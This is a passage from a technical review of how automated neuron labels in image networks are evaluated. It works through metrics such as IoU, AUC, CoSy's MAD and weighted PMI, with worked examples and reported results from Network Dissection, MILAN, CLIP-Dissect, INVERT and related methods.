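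The main limitation Ji and colleagues note is that these measures capture agreement with class names in the final layer and cannot assess descriptions of the layer before it, which is their paper's focus. For that earlier layer, they use a score based on generated images, on which SIEVE gets 86 percent and CLIP-Dissect 58 percent.

### Do generic captions score well?

Many worry that generic descriptions score well because they resemble almost any reference. For neuron descriptions, the evidence for this is indirect. A direct test would be to give every unit the same caption, such as "parts of objects", or shuffle the captions among units, and measure how much the score drops.

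The clearest measurements come from image captioning. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, examined SPICE, a metric that breaks a caption into objects, attributes and relations and measures their overlap with those in the image's annotations. They built a program that could recognise only ten common classes, including "person", "tree", "wall" and "sky", and listed the ones it found. The program scored 0.11 on 1,076 images, while a trained captioning system designed to write distinctive captions scored 0.10 with longer captions.

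SPICE gives every correct concept equal weight. If an image contains a person, a table and an elephant, "There is a table" and "There is an elephant" both score 0.5. Wang and colleagues proposed a variant that also rewards concepts found in few other images. Under this variant, the elephant caption scores 0.67 and the table caption scores 0.51.

Captioning models also tend to favor common captions, and MILAN uses such a model. Wang and colleagues took the five most common captions in a training set and paired each one only with images that lacked something it mentioned. For 73 percent of images, the model they tested gave one of these false captions a higher probability than at least one caption a person had written for that image.

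MILAN's results are some evidence against the worry that similarity scores favour generic wording, at least for BERTScore. The plain captioner in the earlier table is MILAN without its penalty for common descriptions. If BERTScore strongly favoured generic wording, removing the penalty should have raised the score, but the score fell in all four networks. The penalty was mild, so this doesn't rule out a smaller bias.

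### Subtracting how common a label is

The penalty comes from weighted pointwise mutual information, a formula that Wang and colleagues used to re-rank image captions and MILAN's team adapted to units:

wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of images that most activate the unit. The first term contains the probability that a person would describe those images with the text d, and the second contains the probability that a person would use d regardless of the unit. The weight λ sets how heavily the formula penalizes common descriptions. At λ = 0 it picks the most probable caption for E, and at λ = 1 it picks the caption whose probability rises by the largest factor when the person sees this unit's images.

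Suppose a unit responds to dog noses, and the candidates have these probabilities:

| Description | p(d \| E) | p(d) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.20 | 0.10 | **−1.61** | **−1.15** | −0.69 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| dog noses | 0.10 | 0.005 | −2.30 | −1.24 | **−0.18** | 0.88 | 3.00 |
| black dog noses | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −2.76 | −0.92 | **0.92** | **4.61** |

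The table uses natural logarithms, and bold marks the winner in each column. "Animals" is twice as probable as "dog noses" for this unit but 20 times as common overall, so "dog noses" overtakes it once λ exceeds log 2 / log 20, or about 0.23. Above about 0.59, the penalty is too strong and "black dog noses" wins. The correct description comes first only between those two values, and the formula doesn't show where they lie for a real unit.

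MILAN sets λ to 0.2. With the full penalty, it tended to produce broken phrases, because common words such as "the" counted against a description. MILAN also applies the formula only to the 50 candidates that its captioner's search ranked highest, which limits how far it can favour rare wording.

CLIP-Dissect estimates both probabilities with CLIP. For the first term, it sums a label's log probability over the unit's top 28 images. For the second, it averages how well the label fits the top images of all the units in the layer. Oikarinen and Weng used a λ of 0.6 for this version, and of 1 for a "soft" version that gives the top 100 images decreasing weight. They chose 0.6 and the number of images because those settings worked best on the final layer of ResNet-50, which was also one of their test cases. Many ImageNet classes are specific, including 118 dog breeds, so a penalty that works well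 there may be too strong for hidden units that respond to something broader.

The weights aren't comparable between methods because each method estimates the probabilities differently. When Wang and colleagues tuned λ for a single captioning system, the best value was 0.1 when one language model supplied p(d) and 1.0 when another did.

The formula also doesn't measure whether a label is too broad. MILAN's p(d) reflects how often people use a phrase, not how many images it describes that leave the unit inactive. "Canine muzzles" applies to the same images as "dog noses" but is rarer, so it gets a smaller penalty. If a unit responds to all animals, the formula still penalizes "animals" for being common. CLIP-Dissect's version depends less on wording, but it also doesn't test labels against images on which the unit is inactive. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested the formula as a metric, it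 detected wrong labels with some settings and missed them with others.

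## When does overlap with labelled regions prefer a common concept to the right one?

Network Dissection scores each unit's overlap with labelled regions across a whole dataset, so unlike ratings of top images and comparisons with a caption, it takes into account images that don't activate the unit. But its metric, intersection over union (IoU), also depends on how common a concept is, so it can rank a context label above the correct one.

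### How Network Dissection chooses a label

Bau and colleagues merged five collections of labelled images into a dataset called Broden. It has labels for 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part, along with scenes, materials, textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, although scenes and textures cover whole images. A pixel can have several labels at once, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method then works as follows:

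1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's map of activations.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5 percent of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image, and count the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept by the number that are either. The totals run over the whole dataset, leaving out images that have no label of the concept's category.
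5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that only a small fraction of units pass it even in the most interpretable network. If the active area and the concept's area are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means that less than 8 percent of each overlaps the other. But if each area covers 0.5 percent of the pixels, only about 0.5 percent of each would overlap by chance, so a unit at the cut-off does about 15 times better than chance. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That is a good defence of the comparison between networks, but it doesn't show that any particular unit has the right label.

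### Why rare concepts have a low ceiling

Let α be the share of pixels on which a unit is active, and f the share that a concept covers. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so:

IoU ≤ min(α, f) / max(α, f)

With α at 0.5 percent, a concept that covers 0.05 percent of the pixels can't score above 0.10, even if the unit is active on every one of them. A concept can't reach the detector cut-off if it covers less than 0.02 percent of the pixels or more than 12.5 percent. The metric therefore favours concepts that cover about as many pixels as the unit is active on, a number the researcher fixes in advance.

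The effect is easiest to see with whole images. Suppose 50 of 10,000 images count as active. The unit's true trigger appears in five images, all of them active. A context concept appears in 60 images, 15 of them active.

| Label | Images it fits | Active among them | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Context | 60 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

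The context label has the higher IoU, although the unit is inactive on three quarters of the images that label fits. The true label has no false positives, but its IoU cannot exceed 5/50. Correlation, computed from the same yes-or-no data, ranks the true label higher.

The metrics disagree because they combine precision and recall differently. IoU cannot exceed the lower of the two, so a label with a recall of 0.10 scores at most 0.10, even with perfect precision. For rare concepts, correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall, so high precision makes up for more of the missing recall. But correlation also has a ceiling set by size, roughly the square root of IoU's. The context label has the higher IoU even with only 11 of the 60 context images active, and it would also have the higher correlation if 18 were active instead of 15.

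Whether the trigger is the true label depends on how strongly the unit is active on the 45 images without it. Suppose the unit's activation is 10 on the five trigger images, 1 on the other 45 and 0 everywhere else. The 45 weak images count as active only because the threshold is set to include 50 images. If it included only five, the trigger label would have an IoU of 1, and the context label could score at most 5/60, or about 0.08. Correlation with the graded activations, which needs no threshold, is 0.96 for the trigger and 0.33 for the context, assuming that all five trigger images also show the context. If all 50 activations were equally strong, however, the trigger would describe only a tenth of the unit's activity and wouldn't be the true label.

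IoU can still detect errors. Oikarinen and colleagues found that it almost always falls when they randomly delete positives from a correct label or add false ones. But those tests compare a label with damaged copies of itself, while Network Dissection compares labels for different concepts, some of them thousands of times more common than others. Oikarinen and colleagues also note that it is hard to find one threshold that works well for all neurons.

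### Building labels with AND, OR and NOT

Many units don't match any single concept well. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore lets a label combine several concepts in a logical formula. The search starts with the single concepts that have the highest IoU, joins each to every other concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats. This beam search is much faster than trying every formula but can miss the best one.

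Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU rose 68 percent, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little.

Some of that gain reflects better descriptions. Network Dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula raised this to 0.12. A ten-concept formula that included volleyball courts, tennis courts and baseball fields, but excluded football fields, raised it to 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports fields in general, so "bullring" was far too narrow.

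But the score can also rise without the description getting better. The best formula of up to ten concepts can't score lower than the best single concept, because single concepts remain among the options. And a clause doesn't need to be accurate to help. Suppose an OR clause adds i active pixels and e inactive ones to what the label already covers. The new IoU is (I + i) / (U + e), where I and U are the old intersection and union. This is higher than before whenever

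i / e > I / U

Adding a clause to a label raises its IoU whenever the ratio of active to inactive pixels among those the clause adds exceeds the current IoU. If a label has an IoU of 0.05, a clause raises it even when 95 percent of the pixels it adds are inactive.

In the example above, the true trigger has an IoU of 0.10. Adding an unrelated concept with "OR" raises this to 8/67, or 0.12, even though the unit is active on only three of the 20 other images where that concept appears. Those three matches could be weak activations that have nothing to do with the concept.

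Conversely, excluding a concept with AND NOT raises the IoU when the ratio of active to inactive pixels removed is below the current IoU. A description may therefore exclude a concept simply because doing so removes some inactive pixels.

In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) describe a unit that beam search labelled "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The label implies that the unit responds to ball pits unless they are in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't test that claim. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has the same IoU and doesn't make that claim.

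Their main contribution is an algorithm that is guaranteed to find a formula with the highest possible IoU within set limits on length and structure. With a large set of overlapping concepts, it returned a different formula from beam search for 9 percent of units in a ResNet, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in a DenseNet. Some of these cases were ties, like the ball pit formulas. Where the formulas differed, the average IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet. Since many labels changed with so little effect on their scores, a small lead in IoU is a weak reason to prefer one formula.

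Mu and Andreas also report that 42 percent of their single-concept labels belonged to only one unit, compared with 97 percent of labels with up to three concepts, and they take this as a sign of significant specialisation. But 1,105 concepts can form about 12 billion three-concept formulas, counting equivalent ones separately, so even units that behave similarly would rarely get identical labels.

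*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, criticises Mu and Andreas for not validating the formulas. That is a little harsh, because Mu and Andreas used some of the formulas to predict how editing an image would change a network's answer. One unit that contributed to the answer "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. When they made the water blue, several networks answered "grotto" instead. This is better evidence for an AND NOT clause than a higher IoU would be. However, they chose these examples by hand and measured the networks' answers, not the unit's activation.

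### Labels that fit by default

Network Dissection and its successors usually look only at the top 0.5 percent of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) clustered each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. The table gives their averages for a ResNet-18. Their terms for recall and precision are "activation coverage" and "detection accuracy".

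| Range of activations | IoU | Recall | Precision | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

The least informative labels get the highest scores. In the lowest range, most labels were combinations of colours and very general concepts, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recurred. La Rosa and colleagues then ran the search on untrained networks, whose units haven't learned anything, and got this kind of label in every range. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search returns when activations are effectively random.

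The arithmetic of IoU explains why. If activity has nothing to do with a concept, the expected overlap is αf, and the IoU is about

αf / (α + f − αf)

The IoU expected by chance always increases with f, the fraction of pixels a label covers, so the largest label scores highest by chance, and adding more colours with OR makes a label larger. Chance IoU can't exceed α, the fraction of pixels in the range, so it is harmless when α is 0.5 percent. But if a range covered a third of the pixels and a label covered half, chance alone would produce an IoU of 0.25, and passing a cut-off of 0.04 would not be evidence of a match.

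A similar case appears in Mu and Andreas's work on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They counted a unit as active whenever its activation was above zero. One unit had an IoU of 0.586 with a formula that mainly required the first sentence to contain a noun, which nearly every sentence does. Mu and Andreas called this unit's function unclear. A much more informative formula, for a unit sensitive to words for men and women, had an IoU of only 0.123.

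One remedy, used in La Rosa and colleagues' IoU variant ImRoU, is to subtract the overlap expected by chance from the numerator. With full subtraction, a label that overlaps with activity only by chance scores about zero. But the correction doesn't remove the size ceiling. In the earlier example, only 0.3 of the 60 context images would be expected among the active ones by chance, so the context label's score would fall from 0.158 to 0.155 and still be the highest.

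Weak activations affect the network's output even when they receive default labels. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time, between 10 and 14 percent of predictions changed. Masking the lowest range changed about 10 percent. The ranges contain different amounts of activity, so their effects aren't strictly comparable. Still, a default label is better read as a sign that the search found no informative match than as evidence that the activations are noise.

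### How the threshold changes the winner

La Rosa and colleagues also varied the threshold for 100 units, so that the share of activations counted as active ranged from the top 0.5 percent to the top 50 percent. As the threshold fell, more units got colour labels and fewer got object labels.

The size ceiling predicts such a shift. When the top 20 percent of pixels count as active instead of the top 0.5 percent, the ceiling falls from 1 to 0.025 for an object that covers 0.5 percent of the pixels, and rises from 0.05 to 0.5 for a colour that covers 10 percent. The label can therefore change from the object to the colour even if the unit is most strongly active on the object throughout.

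La Rosa and colleagues rejected size as an explanation, arguing instead that units respond to different concepts at different strengths. One of their reasons is that colours and objects have similar average areas, but changing the threshold affects them in opposite ways. This isn't decisive if the areas are averages within an image, because IoU depends on a concept's share of the whole dataset. In Broden, a colour appears in 59,250 images on average, and an object in 491.

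Their other, stronger reason is that equally large shares of the highest and lowest activations produced different mixtures of labels, which size alone can't explain. They also found that weaker activations often cover the area around the object that stronger ones pick out. Lowering the threshold can therefore change a unit's label from an object to its surroundings, both because doing so favours common concepts and because the unit is weakly active in those surroundings.

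### How the list of concepts changes the winner

A search can only choose from the concepts it is given, as *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) acknowledges. Mu and Andreas found a unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which they interpret as a detector of vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search combined the labels of things that tend to have them. Taken literally, the formula suggests that the unit responds to three unrelated objects.

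In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) tried to remove this limit by using a segmentation model instead of regions outlined by people. The model divides an image into regions and assigns each one to a concept from any list the user supplies. The search for formulas then proceeds as before.

The first comparison used the same images and the same list of concepts for both sources of regions. For the strongest activations of 512 units, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's regions and 0.070 with human ones, but only 56 percent of the concepts in the labels were the same. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" in one label and "video player" in the other. Others involved things that tend to appear together, such as traffic lights and roads, which is how context labels arise. Similar average scores therefore don't guarantee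 similar labels, even when the candidate concepts are identical.

Adding a missing concept can help. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list had no such entry, so both methods chose labels like "trade name". When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the new label included them and had a higher IoU. However, adding a concept can also affect those already on the list. The segmentation model assigns every pixel to exactly one concept, so adding "animal" to a list that contains "cat" could shrink the region for "cat" and lower its IoU, even though the unit and the images stay the same. La Rosa and Gilpin recommend putting general and specific concepts in separate lists for this reason.

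The wrong dataset can produce labels that score well but are useless. La Rosa and Gilpin used human-labelled pictures of ordinary scenes to examine a network trained to identify bird species. "Pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, were among the best-matched concepts for the strongest activations. Both scores are far above Network Dissection's cut-off. The units may well respond to something about pool tables, but this reveals little about how the network recognises birds.

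### Should people judge the labels instead?

La Rosa and Gilpin argue that quantitative measures should remain the main way to evaluate these labels, with user studies as a supplement. Their evidence comes from the bird network, where they compared their method with another. The other method's segmentation model could recognise only a fixed set of everyday concepts, and the method put "bird" in every label. They also asked 100 people to rate labels from 1 to 5 on three questions: how many of the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions, how many had the right level of detail, and how many were relevant to telling species apart.

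| Measure, strongest activations | Fixed concepts | Open vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Rating: appears in the regions | 3.83 | 3.32 |
| Rating: right level of detail | 3.22 | 3.27 |
| Rating: relevant to the task | 2.59 | 4.30 |

The fixed-concept labels cover much of the units' activity, but they also cover large parts of birds where the units are inactive, which lowers their IoU. The raters didn't penalize the labels for this, and gave "bird" high marks for level of detail even when the highlighted regions showed only heads or wings. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest this was because participants rated each label on its own and might never have seen a more specific one, and because a label with a single concept forced them to choose between "all" and "none".

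This is good evidence against that kind of study, but weaker evidence against human judgement in general, because these raters, like those who judge top images, saw only what activated the units. Answers to the relevance question did show that "bird" was a poor label, although the question measures usefulness for the task and not fit to the unit. The quantitative measures also have a problem here, because the evaluation reported the same IoU that the search had used to choose each label. If a label was chosen because its concept was common enough, or because an extra clause matched a few more active pixels, it would have the same advantage in the evaluation.

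## Why can a label separate images almost perfectly and still be wrong?

IoU depends on the threshold for activity and on how common a concept is. A popular alternative measures how often the unit responds more strongly to an image that fits the label than to one that doesn't. This measure needs no threshold, and even a very rare concept can get a perfect score. But a label for a rarely active unit can also score almost perfectly while missing most of what the unit responds to.

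### AUC and inverse AUC

Two metrics work this way. Both give the chance that a randomly drawn positive image ranks above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. They swap the roles of the label and the unit:

- AUC: the positives are the images on which the unit is active, and the label ranks the images by how well they fit it.
- Inverse AUC: the positives are the images that fit the label, and the unit ranks the images by its activation.

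Papers that use inverse AUC usually just call it "AUC", which makes the two easy to confuse.

When labels and activations are both yes-or-no, each metric has a simple formula. Let a be the share of positives ranked high and b the share of negatives ranked low. A random pair is in the right order with probability ab and tied with probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. Counting ties as half gives (a + b)/2, which is the balanced accuracy. In terms of the four counts:

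- AUC = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]
- Inverse AUC = ½ × [TP / (TP + FP) + TN / (TN + FN)]

AUC is therefore half recall and inverse AUC is half precision. In the running example, where the unit is active on 100 of 10,000 images, the labels score as follows:

| Label | AUC | Inverse AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Too broad | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Too narrow | 0.75 | 0.9975 |
| Context | 0.944 | 0.724 |

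AUC barely falls for the too-broad label, even though that label fits twice as many images as it should. Inverse AUC also barely falls when the too-narrow label misses half of the unit's images.

### How rare concepts hide errors

The second half of each formula should count the errors that the first half leaves out, but it divides them by a very large number. AUC divides the too-broad label's 100 false positives by the 9,900 inactive images. Even a label that fitted all 100 active images and 1,000 inactive ones would have an AUC of 0.95.

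In inverse AUC, the too-narrow label's 50 misses are spread over the 9,950 images that don't fit it. A label that fitted only one of the unit's 100 images would still score 0.995. If a label has no false positives, the images it misses can lower its score by at most γ/2 (0.005 here), where γ is the unit's activation frequency. The pets unit is active on half of its six pictures, so when "cat" misses two of the three pets, its inverse AUC falls to 0.8. Misses therefore lower the score noticeably only when the unit is often active.

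Inverse AUC does avoid IoU's bias against rare concepts. In the earlier example of a trigger that appears in only five of a unit's 50 active images, IoU was higher for a context label than for the trigger. Inverse AUC is 0.998 for the trigger and 0.62 for the context label. But the trigger would score 0.998 even if all 50 activations were equally strong and it explained only a tenth of them.

A label that is too broad can also score perfectly when a unit's activations are graded. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on cats, 1 on dogs and lower on everything else. "Cat or dog" then has an inverse AUC of 1, the same as "cat", because the metric depends only on the order of the activations.

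### Searching for the best separation

INVERT (Bykov and colleagues, 2023) picks the label with the highest inverse AUC. According to *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), the method needs images labelled with concepts but doesn't need outlined regions, and it works for any unit that produces a single number. Like Compositional Explanations, it can join concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

This search favours narrow labels. If no two activations are equal, dropping the most weakly activating image that fits a label never lowers the label's inverse AUC. A label that fitted only the image that activates the unit most would score 1. INVERT also tests whether the separation is statistically significant, which helps to rule out chance matches. But the test wouldn't reject "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats, because black cats do activate that unit.

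### Making pictures from the label

INVERT can only score concepts that someone has labelled in the images. CoSy, the evaluation method that Kopf and colleagues introduced, can score any phrase because it generates its own examples:

1. Give the label to an image generator, normally Stable Diffusion XL, with a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]", and make 50 pictures.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each picture, and on each of a set of control images. The controls are ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset on which the network learned.
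3. Compare the two sets of activations.

CoSy makes the comparison in two ways. One is inverse AUC, with the generated pictures as positives and the controls as negatives. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

MAD = (mean on generated pictures − mean on controls) / standard deviation on controls

MAD accounts for how strongly the unit responds, so it would separate "cat" from "cat or dog" in the example above. But it has no fixed maximum. For a yes-or-no unit, a perfect label scores about √((1 − γ)/γ), which is 9.9 for a unit active on 1 percent of images and 1 for a unit active on half of them. One network may therefore have a higher average MAD than another only because its units are more selective.

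All control images count as negatives, even those that show the concept, because nobody checks whether they fit the label. This hardly matters for a single ImageNet class, since only 50 of the 50,000 validation images show it. But about 12 percent of the controls show dogs, because ImageNet has so many breeds. If a unit responded equally to all dogs and to nothing else, the correct label "dog" would score only about 0.94.

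"Pug" would also score 0.94. CoSy uses the same controls for every label, so its scores depend only on how the unit responds to the generated pictures. It doesn't penalize a narrow label for the images the label leaves out, and it scores that label above the correct one if the narrow label's pictures activate the unit more strongly.

The next table applies this to the running example, with all 10,000 images as controls. The values are calculated for an ideal unit, not measured, and count each tie as half. CoSy gives ties no credit, but ties are rare when activations are graded.

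| Label | Generated pictures that activate the unit | Inverse AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0.995 | 9.9 |
| Too narrow | 100% | 0.995 | 9.9 |
| Too broad, pictures as varied as the photographs | 50% | 0.745 | 4.9 |
| Context, pictures as varied as the photographs | 45% | 0.72 | 4.4 |
| Context, trigger in every picture | 100% | 0.995 | 9.9 |

The last row matters because image generators tend to produce typical scenes. Suppose a unit responds to boats. Generated pictures of a harbour would nearly always include boats, so the label "harbour" would score about as well as "boat". Only a picture of a harbour without boats would reveal the mistake. "Sea" would probably score worse, because a generator can easily produce a sea without boats.

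The harbour example is an illustration, but measurements show that generated pictures can reveal when a label names the context instead of the trigger, if the pictures leave out the trigger. Bouanani and colleagues found that pictures generated from the label "spider" did not strongly activate the spiderweb feature, while pictures generated from "spider web" did.

A label can also separate images well when it seems too narrow. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) shows a ResNet-50 unit that CLIP-Dissect labelled "squash" and INVERT labelled "schnauzer". Each label separates its pictures from the controls almost perfectly, with a CoSy AUC of 0.97. Generated pictures of acorn squashes and standard schnauzers activated the unit almost equally, at 1.72 and 1.62. The unit apparently responds to both, so each label leaves out at least one trigger.

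### What CoSy's own checks cover

Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on the output units of four ImageNet classifiers, where the class name serves as the correct label. For 50 units per network, they compared the true class name with a randomly chosen one:

| Label | Average AUC, range over four networks | Average MAD, range over four networks |
|---|---|---|
| True class name | 0.98 to 0.99 | 6.5 to 13.1 |
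| Random class name | 0.44 to 0.49 | −0.2 to 0.1 |

Removing the true class from the controls left the true labels' AUC unchanged to two decimals. This is good evidence that missing labels do little harm when the label is a single ImageNet class, which makes up only a thousandth of the controls. The result may not hold for broader labels like "dog".

The average cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings of generated pictures and real photographs of the same class was 0.72 with the best prompt and 0.64 when the prompt asked for a painting. The networks' output units responded slightly more to generated pictures than to real ones, though the two ranges overlapped heavily. Changing the generator's random seed made almost no difference, and the average AUC across six classes and ten seeds was 0.998.

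These results show that CoSy is repeatable and can distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one. The checks don't test whether it can distinguish "pug" from "dog", which is much harder. Oikarinen and colleagues tested metrics on labels with missing or extra positives and found that neither AUC nor MAD was reliable by itself.

Kopf and colleagues also looked at broad concepts by generating pictures for "ladybug", "pug" and every more general term above them in a dictionary hierarchy, up to "entity". Pictures for general terms resembled each other about as much as pictures for specific ones. The test covered only two chains of terms and didn't score any units, but the result is a reason for concern. If the pictures for "animal" are no more varied than the pictures for "pug", they can't represent the range of animals, and the score of a too-broad label will depend heavily on which animals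 the generator tends to produce.

### Which labelling methods score best?

Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare three labelling methods on 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Each cell gives the average AUC, then the average MAD:

| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
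| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

Of the six networks, INVERT has the highest AUC in four and ties in a fifth, but CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD in five. Kopf and colleagues point out that AUC may favour INVERT because INVERT chooses its labels by AUC.

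MILAN does little better than chance, and on one network it does worse than chance. It often produces labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", which an image generator struggles to draw. Its low scores could therefore reflect bad labels, bad pictures or both. Kopf and colleagues reply that people should be able to understand the labels, so difficulty with abstract concepts is also a fault in the labels. This isn't very convincing, because "white areas" is easy to understand and could be the right description of a unit in a lower layer.

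The ranking also depends on the list of candidate labels. Kopf and colleagues added the names of the dataset's classes to CLIP-Dissect's list of common English words. When Zaigrajew and colleagues left those names out, CLIP-Dissect's average AUC on the ImageNet ResNet-50 was 0.87 instead of 0.95, although they also sampled different units.

### What can an activation rate show?

A simpler test is to count how many images that fit the label activate the unit. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, did this for 64 units of a scene classifier. For each unit, they looked for a logical description that fit the images with strong activations but not those with weak ones. They then used the resulting label to find images on the web, and accepted the label if at least 80 percent of these images activated the unit,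 which 32 labels achieved.

One unit, labeled "snowy mountain", activated on 95 percent of the images found with that label and on 53 percent of the images found with other labels. The paper's text defines the second figure as the rate at which another unit is active on the same images, but its results fit the simpler reading above. Whenever the figure is below 50 percent, the unit's median activation on images for other labels is exactly zero. This pattern also suggests that any activation above zero counted as active.

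Because the threshold is so low, 53 percent is weaker evidence against the label than it seems. In a separate sample, the unit's median activation was 5.99 on snowy mountains and 0.23 on the other images, so it responds much more strongly to snowy mountains. But we can learn very little from the two rates about what usually activates the unit. If one image in 100 showed a snowy mountain and both rates held, fewer than 2 percent of the images that activated the unit would show one.

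The target rate is the label's precision at the chosen threshold, so on its own it can't show that a label is too narrow. It can also be high because the unit is active on most images. One unit labelled "cars" was active on 97.5 percent of its target images and 73 percent of the others. Sen Sarma and colleagues therefore ran a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether activations tend to be higher on target images than on other images. Three of the 32 confirmed labels failed the test, namely the "cars" label above, "plant", and "field" for one of the two units with that label.

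Dividing the Mann–Whitney statistic by the number of pairs of images gives the inverse AUC. A label can pass the test without a high inverse AUC, because passing is evidence only that the value differs from 0.5. The label "pole, handrail" passed with an inverse AUC of only about 0.64, if the test used 20 target images and 1,260 others, as the reported percentages suggest.

Neither test could easily detect a context label. Six of the 32 confirmed units are labeled "snowy mountain", which is nearly the name of one of the classifier's ten scene classes. Some of these units may respond to snow, others to peaks or open sky. Web images of snowy mountains usually contain all three, so they would activate all six units.

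Ji and colleagues use a stricter threshold for SIEVE, counting a generated picture only if it activates the unit more strongly than 99 percent of the probing images do. On one ResNet-18 unit, 98 percent of the pictures generated for "curly dense coat" passed, but only 26 percent of those for "small round beards" did, so the test can reject some bad labels. But the comparison between methods is uneven. SIEVE averages 86 percent and CLIP-Dissect 58 percent, but SIEVE's average excludes labels with below-average pass rates. Without that exclusion it gets 73 percent, so about half of its lead comes from discarding labels that did badly on the same measure.

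The rate also depends on whether the generator can produce images like those the network was trained on. For a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's rate fell to 75 percent and CLIP-Dissect's to 43 percent. The generated images looked quite different from aerial views, so part of the drop may be unrelated to the labels.

### Do contrastive examples help?

One way to avoid broad and context labels is to look at similar images that don't activate the unit. Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), Bouanani and colleagues' labelling method, starts with a unit's 30 strongest images. For each one, it finds the most similar image, according to CLIP, on which the unit's activation is below average. It then removes from the strong image's embedding what the two images share:

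adjusted embedding = p − s(p · n)n

Here p and n are the embeddings of the strong image and its contrasting image, both of length 1, and s, which is between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the subtraction. CSP averages the adjusted embeddings, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label whose text embedding matches best. If spiders without webs don't activate a unit, subtracting their embeddings should leave mostly the web.

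Bouanani and colleagues scored the labels in three ways. The first is the mean activation on generated pictures, as a percentage of the unit's highest activation on the probing dataset. The second is the inverse AUC against 500 random photographs, and the third is the correlation between the unit's activations and SigLIP's estimates of how well the label fits real images. The table shows averages over two ResNets and two SAEs, with 200 units in each. SemanticLens is the existing method that CSP extends.

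| Method | Mean activation on generated pictures | Inverse AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 0.81 | 0.233 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| CSP, full strength | 40.9% | 0.87 | 0.242 |

CSP does best on generated pictures. Linear Explanations does best on correlation, which favours it because the method and the metric both cover the whole range of activations. But a higher activation on generated pictures can mean either that a label is more accurate or merely that it is narrower.

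Contrasting images also help when a vision-language model proposes the labels. Given these images, the model produced 529 different labels in 600 attempts, compared with 390 when given only the strongest images. The correlation also rose significantly for all but one of the models tested, by over 18 percent for one of them. This is better evidence that the labels improved, because varied labels can still be wrong.

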